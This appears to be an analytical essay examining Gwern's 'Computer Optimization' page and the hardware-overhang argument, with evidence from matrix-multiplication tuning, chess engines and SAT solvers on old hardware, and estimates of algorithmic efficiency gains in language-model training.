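# Gwern's "Computer Optimization": Unused Computing Capacity and Sudden Gains in AI Capability

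## What the essay says and what a hardware overhang is

"Computer Optimization: Your Computer Is Faster Than You Think" is a short page on gwern.net, the website of Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer on AI, statistics, psychology and other subjects. Its one-sentence thesis is that order-of-magnitude (tenfold) speed-ups are common in software, especially when programmers design it from end to end for modern hardware. The rest of the page is a list of links, many with a remark in brackets.

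Readers interested in AI risk take the list as evidence of a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could support much greater capability than current programs get from them. If AI has such an overhang, better programs could suddenly raise its capability without new chips. This argument comes largely from those readers rather than from the essay.

### The entries

Two of the links concern older kinds of AI program. In a post on chess engines, Hippke estimates that today's algorithms, running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, would have beaten the world champion. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (Fichte et al., 2020) compares old and new SAT solvers, which search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Gwern remarks of this comparison that new software on an old machine beats old software on a new machine.

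"Bruteforcing Breakout" is about Arkanoid, a Nintendo descendant of Breakout in which a paddle bounces a ball into blocks. A player called Chef Stef set out to finish all 36 levels in the shortest possible time, and described the method on TASVideos, a site for speedruns made with software tools. Chef Stef's first bot ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the whole console, and tried only a few thousand paths per hour, while the search needed billions. Chef Stef then took the game's code apart and rewrote in C++ only the routines that affect play, leaving out graphics and sound. To check the copy, Chef Stef replayed the previous record on it and compared its memory values with the emulator's.

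A player can press buttons on every frame, which creates too many combinations to search even at high speed. But most button presses change nothing. The player has a real choice only once or twice a second, such as when the ball reaches the paddle or a power-up drops. The bot branched only at those moments, which cut a ten-second level to roughly 10^15 possibilities, and it dropped any branch that lost a ball or fell behind the best known time. After about a year on six processor cores (hence Gwern's "6 CPU-years"), it had a run of 11 minutes 11 seconds, more than a minute faster than the 2007 record. Gwern had linked to the run in his newsletter, *May 2019 News* (2019), commenting that it was possible "because your computer is faster than you think".

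He overstates the result by calling it optimal play. The bot searched only six of the 36 levels exhaustively, and a later player, eien86, took another 15 seconds off in *NES Arkanoid "warpless" in 10:56.12*. By eien86's account on TASVideos, the new bot ran for a month on 64 cores, or about five core-years. That is slightly less computing than Chef Stef used, and it was done on a less stripped-down simulator. Much of the gain seems to come from eien86 pruning different branches, though the new run also loses a ball in one level, which Chef Stef had ruled out. The choice of what to search therefore mattered a good deal, even in an entry that is supposed to be about raw speed.

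### Where the term comes from

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang" in their 2012 paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". In their scenario, chips keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence stays out of reach, so plenty of cheap computing power is available when somebody finally writes that software. Nick Bostrom called the same idea a "hardware overhang" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He counted it among the reasons why takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond, might be fast. The first human-level program could immediately run in many copies or at great speed.

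The forum LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* uses a slightly different definition, in which an overhang exists when new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind idle hardware that could run a program nobody had written yet. LessWrong's definition requires only that current programs be wasteful, as they are in all of Gwern's examples. The difference matters because an AI company that runs every chip it can buy has no idle hardware but may still have wasteful programs.

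LessWrong's example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology discussed in 2010. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving it. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for roughly 43,000. The gain from algorithms was enormous, but it accumulated over fifteen years and averaged a doubling every year.

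### From speed-ups to a jump in capability

To get from Gwern's thesis to a sudden jump in AI capability, a reader has to accept four claims:

1. Large speed-ups are common in software.
2. AI software has them too.
3. People, or AI systems, could find them quickly.
4. The extra speed would turn into capability.

Gwern claims only that large speed-ups are common, and most of his links support this claim. They show that speed-ups of ten times or more occur in very different programs. It is harder to judge how common they are from a list of successes, because such a list leaves out programs that became, say, only 8% faster after a month of tuning.

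The chess and SAT entries are some evidence that AI software has the same slack, because game-playing and logical search were central to AI for decades. But neither entry measures the training of large neural networks, where AI developers now use much of their compute. The chess and SAT gains also built up over many years, so they don't show that speed-ups can be found quickly. The Arkanoid bot is a partial exception, because one hobbyist found a very large speed-up but then waited a year for the search to finish.

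Arkanoid is also the best case for turning speed into capability, because Chef Stef could copy the game's rules exactly into a program and score every attempt by its time. More search produced better play, which was strange enough that Gwern calls it "a glimpse of superintelligence". Some valuable work also has exact rules and automatic scoring, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check, but a lot of it has neither.

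Gwern comes closest to a claim about AI progress in a footnote, where he writes that AI scaling can continue even if semiconductors do not, "particularly with self-optimizing stacks", which presumably means layers of software that AI itself tunes. He then quotes the game programmer John Carmack on building a bigger machine, a tightly integrated computer on the scale of 10^21 operations per second that would draw a gigawatt and sit in a pool of coolant. Such a machine might not need better transistors, but it would need a great deal of new hardware, so the remark supports continued growth rather than a jump on the computers people already own. Carmack has argued elsewhere that the world could run on older hardware if programmers prioritised optimisation, as Slashdot's *Carmack* (2025) reported.

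The Twitter entry supports none of the four claims. Gwern notes that Elon Musk cut up to 90% of employees and contractors after buying the company, and that former staff confidently predicted crashes within a month or two, which never came. This is evidence about overconfident predictions, and perhaps about how many people it takes to keep a website up, but not about how fast the site's code ran or could have run. *Production Twitter on One Machine* (2023) is a better source on speed. It describes a prototype of the core system for distributing tweets that handled 35 times Twitter's full load on one machine, mainly by keeping the most-used data in memory. The post presents the larger design, a nearly complete Twitter on a single computer, as "educational fun" and not as a good idea.

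### Three sources of speed-up

"Faster software" can mean three things. A better implementation does the same calculation in a way that suits the machine. A better algorithm reaches the same answer with less calculation. Programmers can also adapt a program to a bigger machine to use capacity that earlier machines lacked. The difference matters for an overhang because implementation gains are available today to anyone who does the work, while new algorithms require a discovery and adaptation gains require someone to build the bigger machine first.

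The standard example of better implementation comes from Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*. They argue that as transistors approach their smallest practical size, the most promising gains lie higher up, in software, algorithms and the architecture of chips. Their example is the multiplication of two square matrices (tables of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns, which takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. Tao Schardl, one of the paper's seven authors, uses the same problem in teaching at MIT. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives these timings from the course:

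| Version | Time (seconds) | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python | Share of the machine's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | – | 1 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8× | 9× | 0.007% |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1× | 18× | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5× | 118× | 0.093% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.63 | 3.3× | 385× | 0.3% |
| Loops in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× | 5.4% |
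| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions, by compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× | 23.5% |
| Vector instructions, by hand | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× | 41.7% |

(For divide-and-conquer Schardl's slide prints a gain of 1.4, but the times on it give 2.3.)

The running time falls from nearly six hours to under half a second, though every version does essentially the same arithmetic. C is faster than Python because it works out what each operation means before the program runs instead of during the run. Changing the order of the loops lets the program read numbers in the order they are stored, so each fetch from slow main memory brings in several numbers it will soon need. The parallel version spreads the work over the processor's cores. Divide-and-conquer cuts the matrices into blocks small enough to stay in the cache, the small fast memory beside each core,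 and vector instructions process several numbers at a time. Five of the eight changes gave less than a factor of four each, but the total is large because the gains multiply.

Python is a slow baseline, though. Measured from the optimised C version on a single core, the remaining gain is about 140 times. A programmer who called Intel's mathematics library would have got 0.41 seconds without any tuning, or about 0.30 seconds when calling it repeatedly. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a post on LessWrong, a plain triple loop took over two minutes to multiply two matrices, while the standard Python numerical library took about 40 milliseconds. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and the software that AI developers use already calls tuned libraries, so they got most of this 53,000-fold gain long ago.

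Programmers leave speed unused because they have other priorities. When Leiserson asked a class at MIT what matters more than performance in building software, the first answers were deadlines and cost. Lecturers at MIT (2024) contrast this with the time of the Apple II, released in 1977 with 48 kilobytes of memory, when many programs would not fit on a machine without intense tuning. As hardware improved, most programmers no longer needed to tune their programs this way.

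Better algorithms can also speed up matrix multiplication, but by far less than better implementation can. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two matrices can be multiplied using seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of the usual eight. Applying his method again at every level down reduces the number of multiplications by at most a factor of about five for matrices of this size, and the extra additions offset some of that saving. In the production-planning problem, by contrast, better algorithms gave a speedup of a factor of 43,000.

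Schardl's lecture also gives an example of adapting software to new hardware. The parallel divide-and-conquer program took 1.30 seconds on the older machine and 1.09 on a newer one whose peak speed was about five and a half times higher, so its share of peak speed fell from 12.6% to 2.7%. Rewriting its core by hand for the newer processor cut the time to 0.052 seconds, 21 times faster, at 58% of peak. Some of that tuning would have helped on the older machine as well, but the older machine could never have reached the final speed. New hardware can therefore create an overhang that lasts until programmers adapt their software to it.

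Matrix multiplication benefits unusually well from this sort of work because the slow part is the whole program. In most software, the slow part is only a fraction of the program, and a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 gives the limit on the overall gain. If a fraction *p* of the running time becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if 60 minutes of a 100-minute job become 100 times faster, they shrink to 36 seconds, but the other 40 minutes remain. The job then takes 40.6 minutes, which is about 2.5 times faster overall. With Schardl's factor of 53,000 instead of 100, the overall gain is still about 2.5 times.

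To make a whole program ten times faster, programmers have to speed up at least 90% of its running time. This is why *Tutorial*, a guide to performance engineering for machine learning, advises finding the slow part of the code before optimising anything, and why Gwern's thesis specifies end-to-end design. Programmers can work on the remaining 40 minutes, and then on whatever is slowest after that, but each part is a separate problem, and better code may not shorten the time spent waiting for a disk, a network or a person. In the abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson and colleagues predicted that gains from software in general will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

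## Modern programs on old computers: chess and SAT solving, 2020 and 2021

Chess engines and SAT solvers offer a fairly direct test of how much an old computer could have done with better software. People have written both for decades, many old versions still run, and there are agreed ways to score them. Chess uses the Elo rating, under which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

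### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop

Hippke's experiment, published in August 2020, used Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016. Hippke did not run it on a real 486. Instead, Hippke ran it on a modern PC and limited the number of positions it could search, then played 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older engines to work out ratings. Old benchmark results let Hippke convert each search limit into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and so into a processor and a year. These are some of the results, in steps of about a factor of eight:

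| Speed (MIPS) | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 | Loss from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 139,814 | 3,407 | – |
| 17,476 | 3,318 | 89 |
| 2,184 | 3,225 | 93 |
| 273 | 3,051 | 174 |
| 34 | 2,671 | 380 |
| 4.3 | 1,910 | 761 |

On a computer eight times slower, the engine loses about 90 points at the top of the table and more than 700 at the bottom. At 68 MIPS, Stockfish 8's rating falls to roughly 2,850, the rating of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Intel's 486-DX4, introduced in 1994, manages about 70 MIPS at 100 MHz.

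That is only three years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. It could calculate 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). Stockfish 8 searches about 6,200 per second on a 1995 Pentium, according to a benchmark that Hippke cited later. Positions are a poor unit for comparing such different machines, but the newer program clearly needed to look at far fewer of them.

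Hippke puts the overhang at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. This is the widest gap between Stockfish 8 and the top engines of earlier years running on the computers of their time. For engines from around 2000, one reader put the gap at about 1.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 30), and Hippke agreed. The gap is also smaller on the 386 PCs of the late 1980s, because a very slow machine can't do much with any algorithm.

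Memory is the most obvious weakness of the experiment. Hippke gave Stockfish one gigabyte throughout, which almost no 486 owner would have had. Hippke thought correcting this would shorten the overhang by less than a year. Old processors also searched about half as many positions per MIPS as new ones, which shortens it a little more.

Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, did worse on old hardware. It reached about 3,000 Elo on a Pentium 200, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the compute. Some older machines had too little memory for the larger networks. Of the engines tested, Leela most resembles today's AI systems. If other neural networks behave the same way, old computers are less useful for them than the Stockfish result suggests.

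### How much of the progress is adaptation to bigger computers?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to separate better methods from adaptation to faster machines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a pair of matches between an old engine and a new one:

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its day, and find how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
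2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old engine needs to keep up.

The first match measures how much better the software has become at the job the old engine was built for. The second also includes whatever the new engine gains from being adapted to bigger computers. Christiano wanted to forecast what would happen if spending on AI software research grew enormously, for instance because AI systems did the research, so he needed to know how much software improves apart from hardware.

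Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. Gwern linked to Hippke's post, which already covered the first match, and Christiano replied that he would "probably" give Gwern $100 for the link and Hippke $1,000 for the work.

Hippke (2021) tried the second match that same month in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The first test set Rebel 6, a descendant of one of the strongest engines of the early 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same modern PC. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so Stockfish was much better, but a rating difference can't be calculated from a score of zero.

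So Hippke compared a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, the best processor available for under $1,000 became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. Software therefore contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

Hippke also expressed the split between algorithms and compute in Elo. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the compute. That is 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. It is 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the engine plays only against itself. Hippke concluded that algorithms account for 50 to 70% of the progress and that compute accounts for the rest.

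This probably understates the share of algorithms. The 379 and the 631 come from comparing versions on equal hardware, so they measure the gain from software alone, and the gain from faster hardware should be added to get the total. Software's share is then about 67% or 77%. All these figures are based on games of 30 seconds or less, and part of the gain over Stockfish 8 comes from the small neural network that Stockfish has used to judge positions since version 12.

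Thompson and colleagues find a very different split between compute and everything else in their analysis of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They find that a tenfold increase in compute is associated with 242 more Elo points, and that compute explains 88% of the variation in playing strength. But chess programs and computers improved together, so a regression on this data attributes to compute any software improvement that arrived at the same time as faster machines. Hippke's method avoids this by changing either software or hardware while holding the other fixed. It therefore better measures software's contribution, though it covers only one engine and eight years.

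### Fritz, Fruit and the argument with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacked attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the compute of machines with that of brains or of evolution. In the comments, Carl Shulman, whose discussions with Christiano had prompted the chess question, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour had grown by only a few. He cited the chess experiments as part of his evidence that hardware had driven more of the progress.

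Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, drew the opposite conclusion from chess. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more compute to keep improving, so if other tasks are similar, a rapid fall in the price of compute does not show that hardware is the main driver of progress. Christiano replied using Hippke's graphs. He estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz, the actual winner. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, software mattered several times less than hardware.

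Christiano added that the answer reverses for reaching the standard of 2015, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Both sides could therefore find support in the same graphs. But he thought the factor of 50 was the one that mattered for takeoff. If one chess team in 1995 had obtained the next twenty years of software, it could have matched the leader with a fiftieth of the compute.

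I think that is also the most useful chess figure for a hardware overhang, because it estimates what better software could have achieved on the computers of the time.

 It is smaller than Hippke's two to three orders of magnitude, and the software behind it took two decades to write.

Roman Zhukov's test of a 2005 chess engine shows how poorly old programs scale with more computing time. In results posted to the TalkChess thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), Zhukov matched Fruit 2.1 against an April 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet use a neural network. Both ran on the same processor, but Fruit had about 1,000 times as long to think. Stockfish still won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11. The software gain is more than 1,000 times, compared with 50 times for Fritz, even though Fruit is ten years newer. The two figures differ largely because the comparisons are at different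 levels of play, and gains in neural networks can depend on scale in a similar way.

Chess programmers were still arguing about this result five years later, in *The future of computer chess* (2025). Christopher Whittington said that most of the progress was "hardware enabled", because modern engines rely on more memory and speed than earlier programmers had. Memory is a weak explanation for this match, since Zhukov gave Stockfish only 8 megabytes for its table of positions already searched and gave Fruit 256. But Whittington's opponent, who posts as syzygy, conceded that hardware had helped in another way, because fast computers let developers test each change over many quick games. Without those computers, a programmer in 1994 would have struggled to find Stockfish's improvements, even if the finished program could have run on a 486.

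Some readers of Christiano's question doubted that much about AI can be learned from chess. One argued that Christiano had picked a field with a long, steady record of small tricks, and so had excluded fields that a single breakthrough had transformed. Christiano replied that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", and that the remedy was to study more fields.

### SAT solvers, old and new

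Besides finding values that satisfy a formula, a SAT solver can prove that none exist. Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran solvers from two periods on real machines from 1999 and 2019. The older machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the newer one had a Xeon running at 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They solved this many:

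| Solver | Year | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| *Any of the three old solvers* | | *87* | *124* |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| *Any of the three new solvers* | | *124* | *198* |

Gwern's remark that new software on an old machine beats old software on a new one is right for individual solvers. The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the 1999 computer, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the 2019 computer. The new solver wins eight of the nine possible pairings. (The paper counts only seven, but MapleSat19 also beats Grasp, by 77 to 76.) The two groups tie at 124 if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. The paper calls the result a slight advantage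 for software with no clear winner, which seems fair.

Gwern also describes the result as a "~2.5× performance increase" since 2000. This can only be a ratio of the numbers of problems solved within the time limit, because Fichte's team gives no overall speed ratio. The best old solver on the old machine solved 73 problems and the best new solver on the new machine solved 195, or 2.7 times as many. Pooling the results of all the old solvers on the old machine, and of all the new solvers on the new one, gives 87 and 198, or 2.3 times as many. Gwern's figure doesn't show that SAT solving progressed less than chess, because the factor of 100 to 1,000 for chess measures something different.

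Such a ratio is a very poor measure of speed. The set has 200 problems, so even a solver that finished all of them instantly would solve only 2.74 times as many as Grasp, which solved 73. A problem that takes a solver a week would still exceed the 900-second limit on a computer 100 times faster. Grasp itself solved only three more problems on the newer processor, which had more than six times the clock speed.

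Speed ratios are available for mixed-integer programming, the kind of optimisation used in production planning. Solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). That compounds to a factor of more than 600,000, which the paper calls conservative because a time limit made the older solvers look faster than they were. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the speedup from hardware and algorithms together at three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s. The figure of 2.5 for SAT solvers does not estimate their speedup, which may be larger or smaller than that of mixed-integer programming solvers.

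The table is more informative about how software and hardware work together. On average, the new solvers solved 97 more problems on the 2019 computer than on the older one, and the old solvers solved 27 more. Glucose went from 106 problems to 188 and MapleSat19 from 77 to 195, while Grasp went from 73 to 76. Age isn't the whole explanation, because siege, an old solver, also gained a great deal.

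Solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style help show why. His simplest one tries values and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of hardware progress didn't help it. Another solver also learns from each contradiction by adding a rule to the formula that keeps it from repeating the mistake. It made much better use of the faster hardware, solving 31 problems on the old computer and 98 on the new one.

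The unused capacity of an old machine is therefore smaller than later progress suggests. The new solvers solved an average of 41 more problems than the old ones on the 1999 computer and 111 more on the 2019 computer. Anyone who measured the improvement on the newer machine and assumed the older one could have matched it would have overestimated the overhang considerably. Some recent tuning even seems to hurt performance on old hardware. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race but did worst of the three new solvers on the 1999 computer, and Fichte's team suspects that heavy tuning for modern machines is part of the reason.

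Improvement in SAT solvers was also mostly gradual. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on one computer, using problems from six different competitions. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in every set. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One of the largest jumps came in the mid-2000s. The 2005 winner won by a big margin with the help of a program that simplified the formula before the search began, and many later winners adopted the same program.

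## How much less compute AI training needs, measured from 2020 to 2026

Neural networks also need far less compute than they used to in order to reach a given level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of the reduction in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the 2020 paper that also gave the doubling time for mixed-integer solvers. They calculated how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, a halving about every 15 months.

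In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and estimated a much larger gain in efficiency. By their estimate, training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times more efficient each year. If that factor applied at every scale, the computers of 2012 had a large overhang, because anyone with the methods of 2023 could have trained language models on them as if they were 22,000 times faster.

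Parker Whitfill objected in 2025 that this estimate depends on a doubtful assumption in Ho's model, that every lab has equally good software at any given date. Some labs have better methods and data than others, and this may affect how much compute they choose to use. If the better labs also train bigger models, some of the gains from their skill are attributed to compute, and the estimate of software progress is too low. If their better methods let them use smaller models, the estimate is too high. In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and writes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

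### Gains that grow with compute

The figure of 22,000 also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They treat the compute-efficiency gain as a function, *f*(*C*). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C* / *f*(*C*). For example, if *f*(10^18) is 10, the new method needs 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual unit of training compute) to match what the old one did with 10^18. The assumption is true only if *f* is the same for every *C*. If *f* grows with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent, and any single number for it holds at only one value of *C*.

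The first experiments were ablations, which undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the system then needs to reach a fixed loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The system was a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67 times. A newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44 times, and a newer activation function gave 1.17 times. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

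Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM networks with Transformers, gives 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9. They suggest an analogy with cars. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run worse than a Model T did, because the parts don't fit, so swapping one part exaggerates what that part contributed. (The gains in the matrix-multiplication table do multiply, but only because Schardl timed each change on top of the previous ones.)

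Other papers estimate that mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each word, reduce the compute needed by a further factor of 2, better data by about 3, and better ways of splitting text into units by 1.6. These bring the total reduction to a factor of 76, which leaves a factor of 290 to explain.

Most of the explanation seems to lie in the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. The team trained both at a range of sizes and fitted curves to the part of the loss above 1.9, their estimate of the floor that no model can get below:

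- LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. If an LSTM trained with compute *C* reaches the same loss as a Transformer trained with *C* / *f*(*C*), then *f*(*C*) is proportional to *C*^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Improvements made to Transformers after 2017 barely changed how quickly their loss falls as compute grows.

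A second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the model, so that ten times the compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that the two should grow at the same rate. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute at the sizes his team had tested, but more and more beyond them.

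Gundlach's team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Transformers and the Chinchilla rule, the two changes whose effect depends on scale, account for 88% of the total gain. This share is calculated with logarithms because the factors multiply.

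The small end of the curve matters more for a hardware overhang. The compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year, which puts a 2012 training run at around 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Near that size, the measured gain is the 7.9 above, or 76 with the estimates from other papers. The methods of 2023 would therefore have made 2012 compute roughly 8 to 76 times as effective, far less than 22,000 times. SAT solvers showed the same pattern, with the new ones gaining most on the newer computer.

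The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. In the Epoch AI survey, Ho describes the result as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. The survey quotes a total of over 20,000 from the same paper, at 10^23 FLOP, and the team's later revision is well below that. LSTMs might also scale better with untried settings. The small-scale figures don't depend on the extrapolation, and they are the relevant ones for old compute budgets.

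Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress hard to interpret. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout. Developers can thus produce a high measured rate of progress just by building bigger models with a method they already have. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence against inferring future algorithmic progress from past progress.

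A method that improves with compute even faster than the Transformer does would support the overhang argument, because it would give its largest gains on the largest compute budgets, and developers already have the chips. Such a method might look useless in a small test, and nobody can tell from the historical estimates whether one exists.

### How much comes from better data

Ho's best guess in the survey is that the compute needed for a given capability now falls by about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, though such models cost more to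 run.

Ho finds this rate hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would imply a million-fold difference in efficiency between two fairly similar networks. Scale dependence may explain some of the gain. Better data may explain more, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though Millidge also saw signs that new algorithms were starting to matter more again.

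Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by experiment. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of web text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data multiplied efficiency by 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe multiplied it by 3.7. Together, they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. That is only a third of 12.0 × 3.7, so the separate gains overlap here too.

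Much of the data gain looks like an overhang. Most of the collections are selected from the same public web archive, so a developer who knew how to choose better pages could have had part of the benefit earlier, without new chips. But there is a limit to how much a developer can gain by filtering a fixed archive. Patel and Han also think that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times.

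Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, can save even more compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for 3% of its training compute. However, distillation is of limited use for a sudden jump in capabilities, because somebody has to train the large model first. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the large model, which makes the small one look more efficient than it was.

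*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the training compute of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Some differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers' models, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, which probably affects this comparison, because some of the factor of 61 may come from other models' compute.

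Even among models from the same developer and period, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th. Some of this spread must come from specialisation and from the imprecision of a single test score, but the spread still suggests that many developers could do much better with the compute they have. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the top model of their first period and that of their last. Their evidence for slack is therefore strongest for smaller models that match earlier results.

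One more estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who put 38 benchmarks on a single scale and got about six times a year. Converted to annual rates, the estimates are:

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), language models | 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
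| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large budgets | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han, up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | about 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | up to 2025 | 6× |
| Epoch AI survey, best guess including post-training | 2026 | 10× |

The lowest rates come from holding performance or budgets at a modest level. The highest come from comparing the models that companies release, which mixes in the effects of better data, distillation and scale dependence. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that all imply cost halves every six to eight months, but argues that they reflect three quite different things, one of which is the cost of running a finished model rather than training it.

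### What better code could still add

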